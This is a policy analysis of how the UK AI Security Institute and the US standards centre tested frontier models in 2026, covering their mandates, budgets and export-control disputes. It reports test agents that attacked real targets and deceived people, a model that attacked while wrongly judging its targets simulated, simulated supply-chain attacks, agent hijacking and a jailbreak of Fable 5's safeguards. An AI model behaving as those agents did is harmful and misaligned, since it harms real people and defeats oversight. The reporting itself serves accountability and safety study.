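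Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed system. Staff had also turned off filters that block malicious activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The task was close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods. A more precise mandate would have settled which risks the institute should study, but it probably wouldn't have prevented any of these mistakes.

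The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, so the government's main testers could not do some of their most important work. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened access to the internet, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The end of the pause overlapped with the 17 days in which developers withheld new models at the White House's request.

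To find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, staff then placed it in simulated copies of the original test and examined its reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

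This finding affects how testers everywhere should interpret their results. A developer can excuse bad behaviour in a simulation by arguing that the model knew nothing was real, but Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Their advice applies to another of the institute's results, from September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model attacked simulated software projects in that share of runs. No real systems were involved, but after July the institute had good reason not to dismiss the result as play-acting.

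### Who held the institute to account

Drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost sets three conditions for accountability: outsiders can see what a body did, someone can require it to justify itself, and someone can impose consequences. The institute did well on disclosure. It published a technical report within a week, then an account of its repairs and the study of Mythos 5. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic did its own analysis of the model.

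The questioning was less thorough. On 7 September Narayan reported the incident to Parliament, along with incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. He told MPs that established security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That is a harsh judgment on a security institute that works closely with the NCSC, although he applied it to all the organisations. He described the institute's repairs but did not announce an outside inquiry into what had gone wrong.

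Three days earlier Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had sent Narayan questions about AI incidents. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked about agents at OpenAI that had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and whether reporting requirements were adequate. It did not mention the institute's incident, which had been public for a month. On 13 October the institute appeared before a different committee, alongside senior officials on the last of three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken first, followed by representatives of four developers.

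The most visible consequence was the pause, which the institute imposed on itself. The institute responded responsibly, but largely by choice. If it had kept quiet, MPs might not have known there was anything to ask about.

### The October 2026 debate

The hearing took place during a debate over whether Britain needed more than a testing institute. The White House's request had just shown how easily the institute could lose access. The day after the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control". In November the committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law.

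In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose. Taylor credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. The obvious risk is that developers would share less with the institute if it became part of a regulator.

The government defended the institute by stressing its expertise. In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without people to enforce them. The comparison supports his argument for building expert institutions, but it also shows a weakness in the institute that he perhaps did not intend to highlight. The 1833 act gave the four inspectors a legal right to enter mills. The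 institute has far more specialist staff than they had, but it has no right of entry.

A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri accepted that access would stay uncertain and argued that the institute should depend on it less. They wanted it to help British companies become trusted testers of AI and do more research on neglected subjects, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They warned the institute against spreading its technical staff too thinly, particularly by leading the public sector's use of AI. Promoting the use of AI had been part of the original taskforce's job.

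Their plan is a sensible precaution, since much of that research could continue even if a foreign government blocked access again. It would not replace early testing, which can catch a flaw before it reaches the public, whereas research on tracing agents helps once agents are in use.

### What the loose remit allowed

Some of the institute's work clearly goes beyond what the founding paper described. The paper concentrated on the capabilities of advanced models, and ordinary crime was not among its main subjects. Kyle used a letter to add a team on fraud and child abuse. If a statute had listed the institute's subjects, adding the team might have required an amendment, although a well-drafted statute could have let the minister add new risks.

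The institute has also taken on other jobs without needing Parliament to redefine it. Several other national institutes, including the American one, and independent testing organisations use Inspect, its free software framework for evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October Narayan announced that the institute would play a significant part in developing a shared understanding of technical standards, as Britain prepared to chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It was also to provide evidence for possible changes to the country's cybersecurity rules.

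The study of Mythos 5 is perhaps the best example of a vague mandate helping. Nobody planned in 2023 for the institute to investigate why an agent in its own laboratory had attacked strangers. Within three months of the incident, its staff had recreated it, tested other companies' models and published a lesson for the whole field. They could do this because the institute already employed alignment researchers, whom a strict reading of "security" might have excluded in 2025.

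The institute's failures are fewer but more serious. It could not keep its access when the White House objected, and it could not delay the release of Fable 5 after finding ways around the model's safeguards. It also could not reassure the prime minister much in November, when, according to The Straits Times, it told him there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. The first two failures happened because the institute had no powers, but the third reflects the state of the science and would occur under any mandate.

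It is harder to find work that the institute avoided because its remit was unclear. The closest case is a proposal that it support private testing companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this would go beyond its role as a security research body and need "a conscious political decision" to widen the mandate. But ministers have already added crime and international standards without much difficulty. If they want to add this work too, the limited time of the institute's hundred or so experts is likely to be a larger obstacle than the mandate.

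## The US center for AI testing and its three names

The US center has changed its name twice since 2023, but only the first renaming substantially changed its written tasks. In 2026 officials replaced its leaders, restricted what it published and brought its senior staff closer to the White House, but barely changed its task list. They did not need Congress's approval because no statute establishes the center.

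### From AI safety to standards and innovation

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley Park summit and just after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The department placed the institute inside NIST, which has long experience in measurement and no regulatory role. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director in February 2024. By the end of that year, more than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page.

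The institute had a wide remit to support standards for testing models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and study risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. It survived when President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, though Kelly left the next month. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in NIST's word, "re-established" it as CAISI. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and gave the center a new list of tasks.

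| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | The center since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples |
| American models | Voluntary testing, including before release | Voluntary testing of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Capabilities, adoption, back doors and foreign influence |
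| Guidance | Safety practices, including ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Security practices and voluntary industry standards |
| Other countries | Cooperation with similar institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; American dominance of standards |

The American list dropped individual rights and content authentication, added rivalry with China, and kept voluntary testing for dangerous capabilities. In Britain, Peter Kyle told a parliamentary committee which subjects he was removing, but readers of the American list had to compare it with older documents to see what was missing.

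The new wording is also ambiguous about loss of human control over AI. The list of risks doesn't mention it, but "such as" allows other risks if they are "demonstrable". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that deceives its testers in a simulation demonstrates such a risk.

Some AI safety advocates were fairly relaxed about the change. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on security flaws and model evaluation. He thought the challenge for lawmakers was to give the center enough resources and authority.

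The center also continued some international cooperation that is hard to infer from its new task list. The old institute had helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and NIST still publicises the network's advice on measuring AI systems. The center might have ended this cooperation if it had read the 2025 list strictly, since the only international tasks on it are to fight regulation and win the contest over standards.

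The center's priorities were less clear by March 2026, when its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas: the spread of AI through the American economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). None of the five mentions biological or chemical weapons, which the official task list names. Presentations leave things out, so this probably didn't stop any tests. But an outsider would have struggled to tell whether the presentation or the task list governed the center's choices when staff time was short.

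### The super intelligence order

Trump ordered the switch to "super intelligence" on 29 September in Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers federal websites, letters, reports and other documents that are not statutes, but existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

Giella reports that the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The statute defines that as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, which would include a spam filter. The center therefore has systems to test, at least for now, even though the term read literally would cover only machines that surpass human intellect.

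Within two weeks the center had its third name, which replaced one term with another and added the word "advancing". The mission sentence in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, an earlier version of the center's web page, stayed the same under the new name except that "AI systems" became "SI systems". The tasks from June 2025 also stayed the same, apart from that substitution and small changes in how they refer to other NIST staff.

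A permanent definition could matter more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to propose one to Congress. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that his proposal may also change the statutory definition of AI and will probably affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. According to Giella, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will use the new term only for frontier language models that approach or reach superintelligence.

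If Lieu's meaning became the legal one and the center's task list were read that way, the center's remit would no longer cover smaller models that can help write malicious software, even though nobody had edited the list. The Commerce Department controls the list and could easily change the wording, but someone would have to notice the problem and want to fix it.

For now, the harm is mostly confusion. Wiley warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes. That would be a problem for a center whose job includes helping industry agree on standards.

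### Leaders who did not last

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall then took over and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

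A statute might not have saved Burns, since presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies that Congress creates, but it could have set qualifications for the post or required the government to explain a removal. Without one, the White House could reject a director because he had worked at Anthropic, one of the few companies whose staff have experience testing frontier models. A center that can't hire from the companies it tests has few candidates, although hiring from them puts its independence at risk.

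Other interventions followed. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no reason. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments of models.

Testing continued throughout, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The center still employed some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment work at OpenAI. But it played only a marginal part in the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, even though it had apparently tested one of them days before. No official or developer is legally required to act on the center's findings, or even consider them.

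### The case for moving closer to the White House

Lutnick himself seems to have brought the White House into the center's management. Around April he invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

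A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts differ on whether anyone has changed jobs or only started reporting to a second office. In either case, outsiders can no longer infer from the center's formal place within NIST who directs its work.

The move has a reasonable argument behind it. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders should be nearer to the people making decisions about AI, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Others quoted by ABC News think closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the official's point, because the president's advisers were fighting over Anthropic's models while the government's own testers had little part in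 the discussion.

The British experience also suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish independently. According to Transformer, Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute still publishes results that are uncomfortable for developers and for itself.

Critics fear that political officials will alter or mute the American center's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But the June instruction on publishing, which came before the reporting line changed, shows that officials were willing to control what the public learned, and closer ties would make such control easier.

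The promised money had not arrived by early November either, when ABC News still gave the center's annual allocation as $10 million.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the center's budget differ mainly because they count different things. Congress's regular allocation is $10 million a year, the same as the institute's initial budget in March 2024. In 2026 the center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it spreads the loan over two years.

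This also explains why comparisons with Britain vary. The Associated Press put the UK institute's budget at about eight times the center's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The two estimates imply similar British spending, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The UK institute's often-quoted £360 million covers several years, so it isn't comparable to one year of US funding.

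Larger American sums, of $20 million and $100 million, come from draft legislation. The center can't spend them.

Even on the higher estimate, the center has little to spend for an office that must test American models, follow Chinese ones and write guidance for everyone. According to Transformer, the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. The loan helps, but it will run out, which makes it a poor basis for hiring researchers whom AI companies also want to hire.

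### What the center found in Chinese models

Most of the center's published evaluations since June 2025 concern Chinese models. Trump asked for such work in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, including checks on whether the models repeat Chinese government positions. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the center and the UK institute can test them without the developers' permission.

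The center's first large report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks. The center also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

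Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but readers had reason to wonder whether the center would have published a comparison that favoured China.

The center's next reports weaken that suspicion. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, the center judged Moonshot AI's model to be the most capable yet from China. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and in July it completed a report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that credits Chinese developers on several points.

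That report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also shows how the center works. Staff downloaded the model's files and ran them on the center's own servers instead of sending questions to a Chinese company. They repeated some of Z.ai's published tests to check that they had set the model up correctly. They used versions of the main American comparison models with some safeguards switched off.

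The center combines tests of different difficulty using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the center's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one should succeed about 91 percent of the time.

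By this measure GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. This result fits the UK institute's estimate that Chinese open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months. The agreement is reassuring, but the two bodies share software and methods, so they might share some errors.

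Individual tests separated the models much more sharply in some subjects than in others. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
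| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The science questions barely distinguish the models any more. PortBench is more informative, partly because the center keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Correcting a developer's claim like this is one of the more useful things a public tester can do.

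The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. DeepSeek's result in 2025 was far worse, though the tests differed. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so the tests measure only how easily people could misuse it through prompts.

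### What stopped and what resumed

NIST still published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, weeks after the June instruction to halt publication and nine days after staff finished the report. NIST has since listed a joint exercise with the UK institute, an assessment of Z.ai's next model (GLM-5.3), a guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people to do harmful things. The GLM-5.3 assessment must date from after 14 August, when Z.ai released the model. The incident guide has "Super Intelligence" in its title, which places it after the September order.

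The halt therefore applied to model assessments in June, but the center was publishing at least some of them again by mid-July. The Associated Press reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research," which is too broad for the whole period but may be true of particular weeks. In August, members of Congress asked why reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing.

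The more lasting gap is in the center's published assessments of American models. Since June 2025, apart from its joint work with Britain, the center has named only Chinese models in the titles of its assessments. It published scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models in the GLM-5.2 report only because it needed something to compare GLM-5.2 with. The June instruction may have been mainly about American companies, which would fit the dates, but the administration has not explained it.

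The center's task list allows all of this. It includes leading evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. The AI Action Plan did call for publishing evaluations of Chinese models, where appropriate, but an official who blocked a report on an American model would break no written rule. The lack of a publication requirement matters more than any of the vague words in the list. If the list had required a public summary, with exceptions for dangerous details, the administration would have had to revoke that requirement openly to withhold one.

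The government removed the web section on testing agreements from view altogether, but it doesn't seem to have withdrawn the older evaluations. NIST still lists both DeepSeek reports and a 2024 joint test with Britain.

### Joint tests with Britain and flaws in American models

In April 2024, the American and British institutes signed an agreement to work together, and that autumn and winter they tested two models before release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team found that publicly available jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. The second was OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 percent of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. These scores are very low by current standards, but the reports set a precedent because two governments had examined unreleased commercial models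 and published their findings.

The center's best-documented contribution to a safer product came in 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker could combine them with a hijacking attack to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The center and the UK institute also share credit for Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards.

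The center has fewer known results for 2026. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable described several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center. The center may have given the companies findings that they did not publish. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect, since the center had a smaller staff and had lost two directors.

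The two bodies held another joint exercise in 2026, under the center's second name. But their agreement did not protect British access when the White House intervened in September, and the American center had no authority to object.

### The draft on measuring uplift

In November 2026 the center published draft guidance, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. In a typical study, researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The task might be a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon.

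Such studies measure people's performance, which the center's other tests can't. Its biology test for GLM-5.2, for example, scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer might even slow down someone trying to make a weapon. Measuring performance comes closer to measuring the actual danger, and it could give "demonstrable risks" a more definite meaning.

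Such studies are slow because researchers have to recruit participants, often with particular levels of training, and watch them work for days or weeks. A study would be hard to fit into the few weeks that testers usually get with an unreleased model, and expensive for an office with $15 million a year. The center is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

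## The US government's decisions on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay its own. The US center tested models from both companies but made neither decision, since it has no power to approve or block a release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted against Anthropic under a 2018 export-control law, while White House officials asked OpenAI to wait. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models ten days before the first decision, but officials were still designing the process it called for.

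### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June allows the government up to 30 days with a new model. An earlier draft would have allowed 90, and Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for covered frontier models. Within the same 60 days, they also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models and give the government early access.

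| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tests and the framework | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | White House officials, and the Commerce Department through NIST |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The director of the NSA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other military officials |
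| Submit a model | The developer, if it wants to | – |
| Choose the "trusted partners" who get early access | The developer and the government together | – |

The Commerce Department therefore has only a consultative role, and the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about which models are covered. The order doesn't name the US center. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which are on the center's task list.

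The order does not make clear whether the NSA director decides which models are covered. The agencies must "determine the threshold" for covered models, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Read strictly, this could mean only that the director sets the threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean that the director also decides which models cross the threshold, which is probably what the drafters intended. The federation objects that nobody outside the process could then catch the director's mistakes, and that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

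Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told Fortune (2026) on the day of the signing that so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was fighting with. He gave the example of Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. The War Department (formerly the Defense Department) had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

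The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the developer first shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and it doesn't state what officials should do if they find something alarming.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but only under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that departments already have by law and bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on the no-licensing clause to resist what happened next.

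### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the general public, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government, the UK institute and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

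Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower way around the safeguards. They used particular prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The report reached the government.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality, so it had switched off both models for everyone by midnight.

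Freifeld, who covered the letter for Reuters, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick did not say which finding had led him to that conclusion. Anthropic said that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally, so it had to work out which report they meant.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that the controls stayed in place. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the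 department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what would persuade Lutnick to lift the controls, and who in the administration would decide.

Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. He exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the ban on Fable 5 unchanged. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes some sense because the government could choose who used it.

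On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

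### The "is informed" letter and its legal basis

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that might otherwise need none. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so Lutnick could apply the controls to Anthropic's foreign staff there.

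The department often sends such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, and doesn't publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this use of the power was broader than any before it, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several difficulties with applying the provisions to Fable and Mythos.

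Using a model over the internet may not be an export. A foreign customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, while the model's files stay where they are. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software doesn't count as an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access. The bill is only weak evidence that some legislators think the bureau can't do so yet, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

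It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The statute defines the term as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and Lutnick did not identify one. An earlier rule on AI exports had covered model weights, the numbers someone else would need to run the model.

The order's worldwide scope is probably the hardest part to defend. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd that Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to exclude people from all of them. It also suggests that an exception for published software might have protected Anthropic. By the end of June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order.

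The government had a reasonable case that export controls could apply to the models. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist for exactly this kind of capability, which has both civilian and military uses. Lawfare calls the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. An order aimed at users in China or Russia would therefore have been easier to justify than one that locked out ordinary Canadian users.

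Other departments had no formal chance to point this out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler may be right about such letters in general. But Lutnick had also relied on the provision for emerging technologies, and the four House members had already asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that goes with it.

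### What the US center's tests contributed

Kessler's testimony does not show that the US center was behind the decision, though it could give that impression. He said that the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the center. He was describing where in the department such assessments take place, and he did not say what the center had concluded about Fable 5 or whether Lutnick had seen its conclusions before he wrote to Anthropic. Everything Kessler said is compatible with Transformer's finding that the center played only a marginal part.

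Because of the June halt on the center's publications, the only public account of its opinion comes from Anthropic, which says that the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this. If its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

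Lutnick could have accepted the center's results and still acted. Testers can measure how often a jailbreak works and what it unlocks, but whether the remaining risk justifies taking a product away from its users is a political judgment, which elected governments have good reason to keep for themselves. The problem in June was that nobody had to explain how the test results had affected the decision, or why they had not.

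The center's work was more visible when restrictions ended. It tested Anthropic's fixes, and a week later OpenAI released its new model after the center had tested it.

### The delay and release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

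OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected that it might need to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. When the preview opened on 26 June, only around 20 companies had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the criteria for approving customers were unclear.

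OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from network defenders and others. It called the limited launch the strongest path to a wider one. OpenAI's own tests had put Sol, the top version of the model, below the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not put together a complete attack without help.

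The US center then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later, 13 days after its limited release.

A White House official disputed that the government had given any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. This accurately described the executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for every relevant part of the government to have approved the model, or with a customer list that the government had to clear.

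About a week later, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a voluntary framework backed by such a threat amounts to licensing. The group, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

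The comparison with licensing is partly fair, because OpenAI waited for officials before it released a product. But unlike a typical licence applicant, OpenAI did not know what it had to prove and could not challenge a refusal.

### A framework that only some companies could see

The June order was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements by August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not reveal the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies outside those meetings still had no information about it.

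The order requires the process of testing cyber capabilities to be secret, for good reasons. Attackers might learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the government most, and developers could tune a model to score just below it. These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework, such as how a developer submits a model or how officials protect its trade secrets. The order neither requires nor forbids publishing that part.

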